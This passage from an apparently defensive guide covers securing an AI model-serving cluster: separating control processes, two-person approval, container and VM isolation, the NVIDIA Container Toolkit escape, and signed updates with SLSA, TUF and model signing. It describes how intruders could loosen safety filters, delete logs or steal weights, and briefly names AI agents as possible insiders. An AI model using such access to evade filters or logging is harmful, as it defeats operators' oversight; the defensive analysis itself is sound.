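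The last test is to cut the connection on purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) describes how operators of vital services can prepare for this. They identify the systems that a service cannot do without, rank networks by importance and trust, map the connections between them, build points where they can separate the networks, and then write and test a plan for doing so. The separation is meant to keep the service running during an attack and, unlike an air gap, is not permanent.

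The example company could disconnect its office network for an hour to check whether outside customers can still use the model. The drill would also show, before a real outage, whether the jump hosts depend on the office login service. If they do, administrators won't be able to sign in to make repairs while the office is disconnected.

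## Separating the processes that hold the most power

Firewall rules limit which machines can connect, but not what an administrator or program can do once connected. An intruder who gets through a jump host using an account with full permissions can change everything behind it. Least privilege means giving each person and program only the permissions their work requires. Privilege separation means splitting a powerful program or role into parts, so that an intruder who takes over one part does not get the rest.

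OpenSSH, which administrators usually use to log in to Linux servers, is a well-known example. The part that reads messages from users who have not yet logged in has almost no permissions. To do anything sensitive, such as check a password, it must send a request to a small privileged part that accepts only a few kinds of request. A flaw in the exposed part therefore does not by itself give an intruder control of the server.

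### What an intruder gains from each control process

If all six of the example company's control processes share a server or service account, a flaw in any one of them can give an intruder control of all six.

| Control process | What an intruder could do with it | What must not share its host, account or keys |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Start any program on any of the 40 nodes, beside the model | Key service |
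| Deployment service | Put an old or altered version into service everywhere | Model registry |
| Model registry | List altered files as the approved version | Deployment service; storage for the model files |
| Key service | Decrypt the weights and log in as other programs | Scheduler, and every program it starts |
| Safety-filter settings | Loosen the filter for everyone or for one customer | Deployment service |
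| Log settings | Stop the recording of events or delete old records | All the others |

The scheduler and the key service are probably the most dangerous pair, because an intruder with both can start a program on a node and give it the keys to the weights. Putting them on separate servers may not be enough to prevent this. The key service has to identify the program requesting the keys, and in many clusters it relies on the scheduling software to do so. An intruder who controls the scheduler could therefore start a program under the inference server's name and receive the keys. The key service needs independent evidence of what is running, such as hardware attestation.

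The registry has a similar weakness. Before loading a model, a node can compare the files' hashes with those in the registry, but this check cannot detect tampering by an account that can change both the files and the recorded hashes. RAND's controls for model weights include isolated storage, role-based access, and a central inventory of production models with its own access rules.

A small company may not want six separate servers. It could run the scheduler and the deployment service on the same server, because an intruder who controls either one can already choose what the nodes run.

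### Separate administrators for logs and filters

Separate servers achieve little if the same people have full access to all of them. An administrator who can change both the serving system and its logs can make a change and then delete the evidence, and so can an intruder using that administrator's account. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attackers used one of the three accounts they had stolen to delete records.

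The nodes should send log entries immediately to a server where the serving administrators have no account. The nodes can add entries there but cannot change or delete them. An intruder on a node can still stop it from sending entries, so the log server should raise an alarm when entries from a node stop arriving.

The people who run the serving system should not also control the filter settings. They are responsible for the system's speed and reliability, and a filter adds delay and sometimes blocks legitimate requests, so they may be tempted to loosen it during an outage. If their accounts cannot change the filter, an intruder who steals one cannot change it either. Someone with one of these accounts might still be able to route traffic around the filter, so the filter's administrators should regularly send forbidden prompts through the public gateway and check that the filter blocks them.

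Suppose that six of the company's ten administrators run the serving system, two manage the filters and two manage the logs. If malware infects 20 of the 500 workstations at random, it has about a 22 per cent chance of reaching at least one serving administrator. The chance of reaching both a serving administrator and a log administrator is under 2 per cent. An attacker who chooses targets carefully would have better odds.

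### Dedicated machines, short-lived access and a second approver

A dedicated administration machine is a second computer that an administrator uses only to manage the protected system. It has no email or general web access, runs only approved software and can connect only to the jump hosts. The company can then block all 500 office workstations from the jump hosts, so malware that infects an office workstation through email would no longer have a direct route to those hosts.

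Administrators undo this protection if they control the dedicated machine remotely from an office laptop, because malware on the laptop could then see the screen and type commands. It is safer to sit at the dedicated machine and open an office desktop remotely from there. The dedicated machines also need their own update service. If they share the office laptops' service, an intruder who controls it can install malware on the dedicated machines too.

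With short-lived access, an administrator's account has no rights over the nodes until its owner requests them:

1. The administrator requests access to particular machines for a stated task and length of time.
2. A second administrator reads the request and the exact change, then approves it from their own dedicated machine with a physical security key.
3. An access service issues a credential that works only on those machines and expires after, say, an hour.
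4. The jump host accepts the credential, records the session and closes it when the hour is over.

The jump host has to close the session because many systems check a credential only at login, so an open session can outlast it.

If all ten administrators had permanent access to all 40 nodes, their access would total 67,200 node-hours a week (10 x 40 x 168). If each instead opened five one-hour sessions a week on one pair of nodes, the total would be 100 node-hours. Malware on an administrator's machine can still act during one of those sessions. Administrators also must not be able to issue their own credentials, since the CircleCI attacker used an engineer's right to generate access tokens to get into production. The access service therefore needs the same protection as the key service.

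Approval by two people also makes bribery harder, because a corrupt administrator needs a colleague's consent. Requiring a touch on a physical key for each approval would stop an intruder who has only the approver's stolen token, as the LiteLLM attackers apparently had. Malware on the approver's machine might still change what the approver sees.

Guo and Tomlinson warn that AI agents can also become insiders, because they act autonomously. A company that lets an agent repair nodes should give the agent its own account with few permissions and not let it approve requests.

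### One stolen administrator session

Suppose a company has none of these protections, and an administrator uses one login for email, the jump hosts and the control processes. At 10:00, malware on the administrator's office laptop copies an open session that lasts another 12 hours. The intruder has until 22:00 to sign in to any node, release a different model version, loosen the filter and delete the logs.

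If the administrator has a dedicated machine, the session on the laptop gives an intruder access only to email and other office services. The intruder would also have to infect the dedicated machine, perhaps through a malicious update. An intruder who managed this could wait until the administrator has approval to work on one pair of nodes for an hour.

| | One login for everything | Dedicated machine also infected, with short-lived access and two approvers |
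|---|---|---|
| Time available | Up to 12 hours | Up to 1 hour |
| Nodes within reach | 40 | 2 |
| Changing the model version everywhere | Possible | Needs a second person |
| Loosening the filter | Possible | Needs an account with different rights |
| Deleting central logs | Possible | Needs an account with different rights |
| Copying the whole model | Possible | Still possible |

The protections limit tampering to about 5 per cent of the traffic, if the gateway spreads requests evenly, but they don't reduce how much an intruder can steal, because the two nodes in a pair together hold a complete copy of the model. To copy the 1-terabyte model within the hour, the intruder would have to send out about 280 megabytes a second, which network monitoring would have a good chance of detecting.

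### Processes, containers and virtual machines

Programs that run on one server also need barriers between them. The server's kernel, the core of its operating system, controls memory, files and devices. Programs use these through requests known as system calls. The main barriers differ in how much of the server they leave shared:

- **Separate processes.** The kernel gives each running program its own memory, and separate accounts restrict which files it can open. A flaw in the kernel can expose all of them.
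- **Containers.** A container also restricts which files, programs and network connections the software inside can see. All containers on a server normally use the same kernel.
- **Lightweight virtual machines.** Each one has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor divides the real hardware between them. An intruder who takes over one virtual machine's kernel still has to break through the hypervisor.
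- **Separate hardware.** The programs have no kernel, hypervisor or memory in common. An intruder would have to cross the network or go through the systems that manage the servers.

Kata Containers puts every container in its own virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Deploy with Kata Containers* describes the virtual machine as a layer of defence against untrusted code. The virtual machine also limits which GPUs and other devices the code can use. Google's gVisor is a compromise between a container and a virtual machine. It handles a container's system calls in a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates gVisor as weaker than full virtualisation because it still relies on the host's operating system. gVisor also lacks some system calls, so some programs won't run on it. Kata's virtual machines use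 more resources than ordinary containers.

GPUs complicate these barriers. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, gVisor passes a program's GPU requests to NVIDIA's driver on the host, so an intruder may still be able to exploit a flaw in that driver. A virtual machine usually gets direct control of a whole GPU, which other virtual machines cannot share. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature can divide one GPU in hardware, but *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025) notes that only high-end data centre models have it. When programs take turns on the same GPU, the company has to clear the GPU's memory between them. Guo and Tomlinson warn that otherwise the next program may be able to read what the last one left.

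None of the software barriers protects a program from the host it runs on, which requires special hardware.

### The flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects containers to a server's GPUs, and AI services at all the major cloud providers use it. In July 2025 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw that let a malicious container take full control of its host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* rates its severity 9.0 out of 10.

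This kind of flaw is called a container escape. While preparing a container, the toolkit ran a helper program on the host with high privileges, and the helper accepted settings from the container's image. Whoever made the image could therefore influence a privileged program outside the container, even if the kernel's own restrictions worked correctly.

The flaw affected every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.7, although versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable in only one mode. Version 1.17.8 fixed it, and operators who could not update immediately could turn off the affected feature. Wiz lists version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, NVIDIA's tool for managing GPUs on Kubernetes, as affected, while AhnLab lists it as the fixed version. Operators should therefore check which toolkit version is installed.

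Wiz reported the flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit in May at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, and does not describe any real attack that used it. EGI, a federation of computing centres for European research, still treated it as urgent. Its *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025), dated 17 July, gave sites a week to install the fix, apply another protection or remove the software. Sites that did not act risked suspension.

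The harmful settings arrive inside an image that the company downloads, so a firewall would not have prevented the attack. In the example company, a malicious image could misuse the model on its node even without escaping its container. If it escaped, it could also take over every other container on that node and use the host's credentials. If the company had put a control process on the same node to avoid using another server, the intruder would gain control of that process too. Control processes should therefore never run on the serving nodes.

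Wiz, which had found a similar escape in the same toolkit a year earlier, concludes that containers "are not a strong security barrier" and advises adding at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation. Wiz sells cloud security products, but NVD's *CVE-2025-23266 Detail* also states that an attacker could run code with elevated permissions and tamper with data. If the container and the toolkit had been inside a virtual machine, this flaw alone would have given an intruder control of that virtual machine, not the physical server.

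### How much stronger isolation slows GPU work

*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (Gershon, Seelam and colleagues, 2024) compares running jobs in virtual machines with running them directly on servers with eight A100 GPUs each. One training job processed 147,000 words per second directly on the server and 140,000 in a virtual machine, a loss of about 5 per cent. In other tests the loss was at most 5 per cent, and the virtual machine was sometimes slightly faster. IBM first had to adjust the firmware, network cards, hypervisor and guest operating system, which improved network performance two- to tenfold over the default settings.

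In *MaLV-OS*, Bitchebe and Balmau (2025) found a larger difference on older V100 GPUs. Training took 13 per cent longer on average in a virtual machine, and 37 per cent longer for an image-analysis job on eight GPUs. That job prepares a lot of data on the server's main processor, and the virtual machine slowed this work down. They expected a larger gap on newer GPUs, but IBM's results suggest that careful tuning can remove most of it.

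IBM's 5 per cent is probably the better guide for serving a language model, because turning text into tokens takes little work on the main processor. dstack, which makes software for managing GPU machines, found almost no difference in training or inference on a single AMD MI300X. A provider of GPU machines supported the test, which could not measure traffic between nodes because it used only one GPU.

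Other kinds of isolation also reduce performance only modestly. gVisor (2021) reports that, after tuning at the Chinese company Ant, 70 per cent of applications on gVisor had less than 1 per cent overhead and another 25 per cent had less than 3 per cent. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) tests a method that keeps users' data apart inside a serving system by tracking how the data moves through the GPU. The method reduced throughput by up to 2.3 per cent in one version and up to 4.1 per cent in another. It is designed to protect users from each other, so it does not replace a barrier between a container and its host.

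The example company would need about two more nodes to handle the same traffic at a 5 per cent loss, and about five more if each request took 13 per cent longer. Control processes don't use GPUs, so the company can put them in virtual machines or on dedicated servers without slowing down the model.

### The management controller on each server

An intruder may be able to bypass all these barriers through the baseboard management controller, which runs beneath the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson cite known flaws in these controllers that leak credentials, allow full remote access or let an attacker move from the controller into the server. Altered firmware can survive a new disk or a fresh operating system, so a company that only reinstalls its software after an attack may leave the intruder in place.

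An attack can also start on the server. On many server models, someone with full control of the operating system can change the controller's settings without its password. An intruder who escapes from a container might then use the controller to reach the management network and attack the other 39 servers.

The separate management network therefore also has to stop the controllers from contacting each other, which they have no need to do. Each controller should have its own password and accept connections only from a designated management server. A 48-port switch has room for all 40 controllers, so the extra network would cost little compared with the GPUs.

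SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* reports that the security company Lava Labs ranked insecure management networks of this kind fourth among ten risks to AI data centres. Automation is part of the danger, because a program that can update the firmware on all 40 servers is as powerful as any control process. The program needs its own account, with credentials that the scheduler does not hold, and two people should approve each firmware change.

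Renting a whole physical server keeps other customers' programs off the machine, but Guo and Tomlinson warn that full access to a server makes firmware attacks feasible. A virtual machine normally prevents its user from reaching the physical server's firmware, unless the user can break through the hypervisor.

### Delays and workarounds

Engineers may object that separation slows urgent repairs and that people under pressure will find ways around it. Some evidence supports them. CISA's testers found 61 private login keys in one organisation's shared files. Keeping keys there is convenient but defeats the purpose of separate accounts. PyTorch's internal services omit authorisation for speed. Guo and Tomlinson say that organisations often adopt AI tools faster than they can develop security procedures for them.

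The evidence that separation has to slow work down is weaker. Gershon and colleagues report that virtual machines made IBM's operations more flexible, because staff could move servers between training and inference within minutes. After its breach, CircleCI gave fewer employees access to production, which suggests that some employees who had access did not need it. Neither case measures how long administrators wait for approval or how often they evade the rules.

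The time spent on approvals depends mainly on how many the company requires. In the example company, ten administrators who each open five sessions a week make 50 requests. If a colleague spends three minutes on each, approvals take two and a half hours a week. If the company also required approval for routine tasks such as reading health reports, and the number rose to 1,000 a week, approvers would need 50 hours, and many would probably stop reading the requests. Something similar happened at the government organisation CISA tested, where thousands of false alarms hid the real ones. Approval is best kept for actions that change a node or a control process, and administrators can read health reports without it.

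The company also needs a way to make repairs at night when no second administrator answers. A "break glass" account would allow this, but it can recreate the all-powerful login the company tried to remove. A safer version would require two physical keys stored in different places, give no access to the logs, and alert the log administrators as soon as someone used it. After each use, the company would replace the account's credentials and review every change made with it.

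## Signed updates and checks before code runs

After two administrators approve a change to the serving system, the nodes fetch a file that has passed through a build server, a registry and a deployment service. An intruder in any of these could replace the file after the approval. Each node therefore needs to check that it has the approved file before running it, and the check has to work even if an intruder controls the machines that delivered the file.

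### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash alone cannot protect a node from an intruder who can replace both the file and its recorded hash, as in the model registry. Digital signatures avoid this problem with two related keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have:

1. The signer calculates the file's hash and uses the private key to turn it into a signature, a short block of data.
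2. The node calculates the hash of the file it has received.
3. The node uses the public key to check that the signature matches this hash.

If anyone changes a signed file, the signature check fails, and nobody can make a new signature that passes without using the private key. The node must also have the right public key, because an intruder who can replace that key can make the node accept anything they sign.

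A valid signature shows only that someone used the private key on exactly this file. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes a 2008 attack on the Linux company Red Hat. The attacker broke into a system Red Hat used for signing and produced signed malicious versions of OpenSSH. Red Hat believed the attacker never obtained the key, because it was stored in special hardware. The attacker didn't need a copy, because the compromised system could get files signed.

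### Six checks on one update

Suppose a developer at the example company repairs a flaw in the serving software. The repair could go through these steps on its way to the nodes:

1. **Reviewed source.** A second developer reads the change before it enters the main repository.
2. **Isolated build.** A new temporary machine fetches the reviewed source and the pinned dependencies and builds the container. The build platform then deletes the machine.
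3. **Signed provenance.** The build platform records which source and instructions it used, adds the container's hash and signs the record. It does this outside the temporary machine, so code that runs during the build cannot reach the signing key.
4. **Release signature.** After testing and approval, the release managers sign the container's hash with their own keys.
5. **Check at admission.** Before the scheduler places the container on a node, a separate program checks both signatures. It also compares the provenance with the company's rules, such as which repository and build platform the container must come from.
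6. **Check at start.** The node repeats the signature checks itself before it starts the container.

| Check | Attack it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed source | One developer, or one stolen account, adds malicious code | Harmful code that looks harmless |
| Isolated build | One build leaves altered files behind for the next | A poisoned dependency on the approved list |
| Signed provenance | Someone releases a package built elsewhere or from different source | Tampering by someone who controls the build platform |
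| Release signature | Someone alters the container in the registry or on its way to the node | Anything altered before signing |
| Check at admission | Someone tries to deploy an unapproved container through the scheduler | A container started without the scheduler |
| Check at start | Someone alters the container after admission or bypasses the scheduler | Tampering with a program that is already running |

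The last check, on the node, matters because an intruder who controls the scheduler may be able to turn off the admission check. The node's check only helps if the scheduler's account cannot change the node's public keys or rules.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification for protecting software from tampering, lists several real attacks that checks like these could have caught. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, a contractor added code that redirected money to himself. A second reviewer could have caught the change. At Codecov, which makes software-testing tools, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where customers downloaded the real one. Provenance would have shown that the file did not come from the expected build.

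A provenance check would probably also have rejected the LiteLLM packages of March 2026, because the attackers uploaded them directly to PyPI. The malicious image of October came from LiteLLM's own pipeline, which had been altered, so a check on the pipeline's identity alone might have accepted it. The rules should therefore also specify the build instructions.

With signatures, an intruder who uses a wrongly granted permission to put a file in the registry still cannot get the nodes to run it. A company could instead rely on permissions that let only the pipeline write to the registry, but SLSA calls such settings "almost impossible to get right and keep right", because people and programs gradually collect permissions they should not have.

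The strictest proposal is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) for systems that must resist attacks by the most capable states. On the machines that hold the most sensitive weights, only listed programs may run, and all code must first be tested and signed. The accelerators must also reject unsigned firmware and programs, even if an intruder controls the server around them. According to the draft, an intruder could still combine approved operations in an order that leaks data.

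### SLSA's build levels

Even signed provenance records for every package give a company little protection if an intruder can forge them, so SLSA's *Build* page grades how hard they are to forge.

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A provenance record exists | Catches mistakes, but is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Reveals tampering after the build |
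| 3 | The platform also keeps builds apart and keeps its signing key away from their code | Makes tampering during the build much harder |

The Ultralytics attack shows the difference between levels 2 and 3. The project's own pipeline built the malicious release, so at level 2 it could have signed a true record of where it built the package, and the package would still have been malicious. The poisoned cache let one build influence another, which level 3 forbids even within the same project.

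A SLSA level applies to one package and not to its dependencies, so a level 3 container can include a level 0 library. The levels also do not cover whether the developers write good code or are honest. The example company should aim for level 3 for its own containers and check its most important dependencies separately. If the company's own machines run the builds and write the provenance, those machines have to meet the level 3 requirements too.

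### SolarWinds and the limit of signatures

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had compromised its build platform. According to SLSA, the attackers had installed a hidden program there that added malicious behaviour during each build. Reviewers therefore could not find the malicious code in the repository. SolarWinds then signed the finished software. SignPath's *SLSA in Enterprise Environments* notes that the signature was valid, so the release passed every signature check. SignPath sells code-signing products, so it has little reason to exaggerate this weakness of signature checks.

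The same attack on the example company would get past most of the six checks. The second developer would see clean source, the release managers would sign the container they received, and all 40 nodes would accept it. The provenance check might not help either, because an intruder who fully controls the build platform can make it sign a false record.

SLSA lists SolarWinds among the attacks its framework could have prevented, but its entry for SolarWinds claims only that the higher levels would have made it harder to forge provenance and stay in the system. The weaker claim is more convincing, since level 3 keeps the signing key away from code inside a build but still relies on the platform that runs the build. SLSA is also developing a track for build environments, meant to detect tampering with the build machine's core components.

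SolarWinds later measured its own builds against level 4, the strictest level in an early version of the specification. It met many of the requirements but reported that some gaps remained.

### Building the same source twice

A build is reproducible if repeating it with the same inputs gives a bit-for-bit identical file. Many builds are not reproducible, because the file may contain the build time or list its parts in a random order. Once developers have removed such differences, they can build the same source on a second, independent platform and compare the hashes of the two files. This could have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the file from the compromised platform would have contained extra code and its hash would not have matched that of a file from a clean platform.

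SLSA calls this a "verified reproducible" build and warns that it does not solve everything. If the source or a dependency is malicious, both platforms will build the same malicious file. The platforms also have to be independent, because an attacker who finds a flaw in pipeline software they share can compromise both and make their results match. SLSA says that running several independent in-house platforms is probably too expensive for a company that does not publish its source.

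That seems too pessimistic for a few small programs. The example company could limit double builds to the gateway, the deployment service and the safety-filter service. The log administrators would run the second build platform on different pipeline software, so that no account controlled both platforms. The company could add the inference engine later, since it is large and has many dependencies.

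Independent rebuilding does not work for the model's weights, because repeating the training would cost as much as the original run and arithmetic spread over many accelerators often gives slightly different results each time. Smaller steps, such as converting the finished weights to another file format, can be repeated and the results compared.

### The Update Framework

An ordinary signature stays mathematically valid indefinitely, so an intruder can reuse old signed software. Suppose the company once signed a container with a version of vLLM that could run code from a malicious message. In a rollback attack, an intruder who controls the registry offers that container again. The nodes install it because its signature is valid, and the intruder can then exploit the old flaw. In a freeze attack, the intruder keeps showing the nodes an outdated list of updates, so they never learn about a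 repair.

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for update systems that resist both attacks and continue to work safely when someone steals some of the signing keys. It divides the signing among four roles:

| Role | What it signs | What someone who holds only this role's keys can do |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Replace all the other keys and send malicious updates |
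| Targets | The list of approved files, with their hashes and sizes | Nothing immediately |
| Snapshot | The current version of every list | Nothing immediately |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest | Hide new updates for a limited time |

The third column follows the analysis by Samuel and colleagues, who called the snapshot role the release role. It applies to an attacker who has enough keys to sign for the role and can answer the nodes' requests. Without the root keys, an attacker needs all three of the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys to send a malicious update.

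A node checks for updates in this order:

1. It downloads the timestamp statement and learns which snapshot is current.
2. It downloads the snapshot and learns which list of approved files is current.
3. It downloads that list, which gives the hash and size of the new container.
4. It downloads the container and compares its hash and size with the list.

For each signed file, the node checks the signatures, the expiry date and the version number. It rejects a list with a lower version number than the last one it accepted, which stops a rollback. If the timestamp statement is valid for 24 hours, the node can detect a freeze within a day. The node's clock must be right, because an intruder who turns it back can make an expired file look current.

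If a new version is faulty, a company can return to an older one by signing a new list that has a higher version number and names the older container.

The drawback of expiry is that if the signing service fails for more than a day, the nodes stop accepting updates until someone repairs it. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular re-signing "by far the most controversial part" of the design, since it addresses a fairly narrow threat. The threat is broader for AI serving, where several engines have had flaws that let a stranger run code.

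TUF does not protect the steps before signing. Samuel and colleagues assumed that a project's internal processes are secure, so TUF would have delivered the compromised SolarWinds release as a valid update. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that TUF also cannot establish which registry is the proper source for a package name. The false torchtriton package relied on that confusion. A related framework, in-toto, addresses some of what TUF leaves out by checking that an authorised party carried out each step of the build.

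TUF is widely used outside AI. Moore, Kuppusamy and Cappos (2023) report in *Artemis* that many companies distribute software with it, and that a standard called Uptane protects wireless updates for millions of cars.

### How much a second signature helps

TUF lets each role require several signatures. Under a two-of-three rule, three people hold keys and any two of them must sign. Suppose that each key has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others:

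- The chance that exactly two keys are stolen is 3 x 0.05² x 0.95, or 0.7125 per cent.
- The chance that all three are stolen is 0.05³, or 0.0125 per cent.
- The chance that the rule fails is the sum, 0.725 per cent.

With a single key, the chance would be 5 per cent, so the rule reduces the risk to about a seventh of that. It also lets the company keep signing updates if one person loses a key. A two-of-two rule would lower the chance to 0.25 per cent, but one lost key would stop all updates.

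The calculation assumes that the keys would be stolen independently. Suppose that all three people keep their keys on similar laptops that get updates from the same service. Whoever compromises that service can take all three keys. If this is the only way to steal them, the chance of losing all three is 5 per cent, and the rule is no better than a single key.

If each key still has a 5 per cent chance of theft, but there is a 1 per cent chance that one attack takes all three, the rule fails with a probability of about 1.5 per cent, twice as high as before. Stealing several people's credentials in one campaign is realistic, since the attackers who targeted LiteLLM in October apparently held tokens for three engineers' accounts.

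Samuel and colleagues warn that keys stored together have "the security properties of a single key". They recommend using separate systems, different passwords and different types of key, and generating the keys with different programs in case one program makes weak keys. The example company could keep one root key in a safe on site, one with a manager in another city and one in a bank. It rarely needs the root keys, so the inconvenience is small. For the targets keys, which it uses more often, the company could give each release manager a different kind of signing device.

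The snapshot and timestamp keys usually sit on a server that signs automatically. An intruder who takes over that server gets both, which leaves the targets keys as the only obstacle to a malicious update. Samuel and colleagues therefore recommend a threshold for the root and targets roles and consider a single key enough for the other two.

### Signing without a long-lived key

People lose keys, copy them to the wrong place and forget to replace them. Sigstore, a free signing service and set of tools, removes the need to keep one:

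1. The signer, who may be a person or a build pipeline, logs in through an identity provider.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key for a few minutes.
3. The signing tool signs the file, records the event in a log and discards the private key.
4. The recipient checks the signature, the signer's identity and the proof that the event is in the log.

The log only allows additions, so nobody can quietly remove an entry. *model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation of a tool that uses Sigstore, explains that the log makes signing events discoverable. If an intruder signs something in the company's name, the company can find the entry, as long as someone watches for unexpected ones.

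This method replaces the risk of a stolen key with the risk of a stolen login. Malware that copies an engineer's open session, as in the CircleCI case, might be able to sign files under the engineer's name. The example company should therefore accept release signatures only from its build pipeline's identity and from named release managers who use physical security keys. A company that does not want to reveal its releases in a public log can run a private copy of Sigstore, but it then has to protect the private log from its own administrators.

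### Signing a model's weights

If a company signed each of a model's files separately, an intruder could combine the signed weights of one version with the signed configuration of another. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) covers the whole set with one signature. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that works as follows:

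1. The signing tool calculates a hash of every file, including weights, configuration and tokenizer.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, leaving the model unchanged.
4. Before using the model, the recipient checks the signature, calculates all the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.

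If the example company's 1-terabyte model is split into 200 files of 5 gigabytes each, the manifest has roughly 200 entries and is a few dozen kilobytes in size. The signature can use Sigstore, the company's own certificates or an ordinary key pair.

If a node checks the files in shared storage and then reads them again to load the model, an intruder can swap a file between the two reads. The node should instead calculate the hashes from the same data that it loads into memory, which also avoids reading the model twice.

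A signed model can still be harmful, because the signature also covers any backdoor or malicious Python file that was there before signing.

Publishers have begun to adopt model signing. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025, and calls NGC the first major model hub to offer signatures. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting it as well. The SL5 draft of March 2026 requires signatures on code, but it is a proposal and doesn't show what companies do. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many users check a model's signature before running the model.

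Checking a model's signature is optional in NGC. Users who follow the instructions download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate from NVIDIA's own online services, so an intruder who controlled those services could replace all three and the check would still succeed. A company can avoid this by obtaining the certificate once, confirming it through another channel and keeping its own copy. NVIDIA also advises users to check the hash of the verification tool, because it too is a PyPI package.

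### How long to wait before updating

Signatures show where an update came from, but the company still has to decide when to install it. Waiting gives attackers more time to exploit known flaws, while updating immediately risks installing a malicious or faulty version that others would have discovered a day later.

Attackers now exploit flaws much sooner. In 2018, they began 63 days after a flaw's disclosure on average, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates the average at minus seven days, which is negative because attackers often start before the supplier has released a patch.

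The security company Rapid7 (2026) measured how long after publication serious flaws appeared on CISA's list of exploited flaws. The median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5 days in 2025, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. Attackers may exploit a flaw before CISA lists it, so the actual time from publication to exploitation is probably shorter.

These averages cover only flaws that attackers are known to have used. Rapid7 counted 146 such cases among the serious flaws disclosed in 2025, twice as many as the year before but only 0.8 per cent of the total. The AI company therefore does not need to treat every repair as an emergency, as long as it can tell which flaws attackers are using or which are exposed to many machines.

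Installing updates quickly can't stop an attack that begins before the patch exists, when only other defences, such as a closed network, can help. It does stop attackers who try to exploit the same flaw later. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before a patch was available, and three more did so afterwards.

The reason to wait before installing a new release is that it may be malicious. Waiting 24 hours would have avoided four of the five attacks compared earlier, which involved torchtriton, Ultralytics, LiteLLM and agent-framework, and waiting a week would have avoided all five. This partly depends on other people not waiting, because some attacks were discovered only after users had installed the package. Waiting a week would not have helped with SolarWinds, whose malicious releases went unnoticed for months.

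The example company could use different rules for different updates:

| Update | Wait | Release to the nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Repair for a flaw that attackers already use | None | All 40 within hours |
| Other security repair | 1 day | 2 nodes, then all 40 a few hours later |
| New features and routine changes | 7 days | 2 nodes, then 10, then all 40, a day apart |

Routine changes take nine days to reach the last node. That would be too slow for an urgent repair, since Rapid7's median for exploited flaws is five days. Staged release mainly limits accidental damage, since a version that crashes takes down only 2 of the 40 nodes on the first day. It does less for security, because an intruder needs only one node that still has the flaw.

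An attacker can also label a malicious version as an urgent repair. Before shortening the wait, the company should look for independent confirmation, such as an entry on CISA's list. The urgent route should shorten the wait and the stages but keep the signatures and the second approver, because otherwise an intruder could avoid those checks by declaring an emergency.

### Rebuilding after an intrusion

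After an intruder has had control of a server, deleting the malware that defenders found may leave other malware in place. Erasing the server and reinstalling everything is safer. Google Cloud says modern ransomware leaves its victims with the choice to "pay or rebuild".

It is hard to know which copies are clean. SecurityWeek reports that the median intruder in investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, went undetected for 14 days in 2025, up from 11 days in 2024. A backup from last week may therefore contain an intruder's changes. A valid signature does not prove that an image is clean, because the company may have signed it after the intruder altered it.

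The example company could rebuild in this order:

1. **Disconnect the zones and save the evidence.** The log administrators copy the central logs and the disks of affected servers, then estimate when the intrusion began.
2. **Replace the signing keys.** The holders of the offline root keys sign a new list that leaves out every key the intruder might have used.
3. **Restore the firmware.** Administrators check or replace it before they install any software.
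4. **Rebuild the build platform.** They install it from copies made before the intrusion, and check their hashes against records that the intruder could not change.
5. **Rebuild the control processes.** They build new containers from source that two people have reviewed again, starting with the key service and the registry.
6. **Rebuild the nodes and load the model.** Each node checks the weights against a manifest that the company signed before the intrusion and kept offline.
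7. **Replace passwords and tokens, then reconnect.** The gateway comes back first, and administrators watch for attempts to use the old credentials.

The second step fails if attackers have stolen the root keys. The TUF specification says that safe recovery is then "nearly impossible", because the attackers may already have installed malware on the machines that accept those keys. Fedora, a Linux distribution, faced a similar problem in 2008, when an attacker broke into its signing server. Fedora sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one, which the attacker might have had. The example company is better placed because it owns its nodes, so its administrators can install a new root key on each one by hand.

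Loading the 1-terabyte model onto all 20 pairs of nodes takes about 33 minutes if the storage system can supply 10 gigabytes a second in total. CircleCI took about six hours to replace its possibly exposed machines. Deciding which source, images and keys are still safe can take much longer. The company can shorten that work by keeping dated manifests, provenance records and build logs where the serving administrators can't access them.

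The company should also rehearse the rebuild on at least one pair of nodes. A rehearsal may reveal that a build needs a package that is no longer available, or that the only copy of the instructions is on the office file share. An image from before the intrusion may still have the flaw that let the intruder in, so administrators have to fix the flaw and sign the new image before they reconnect the network.

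## Hardware isolation and proof of what is running

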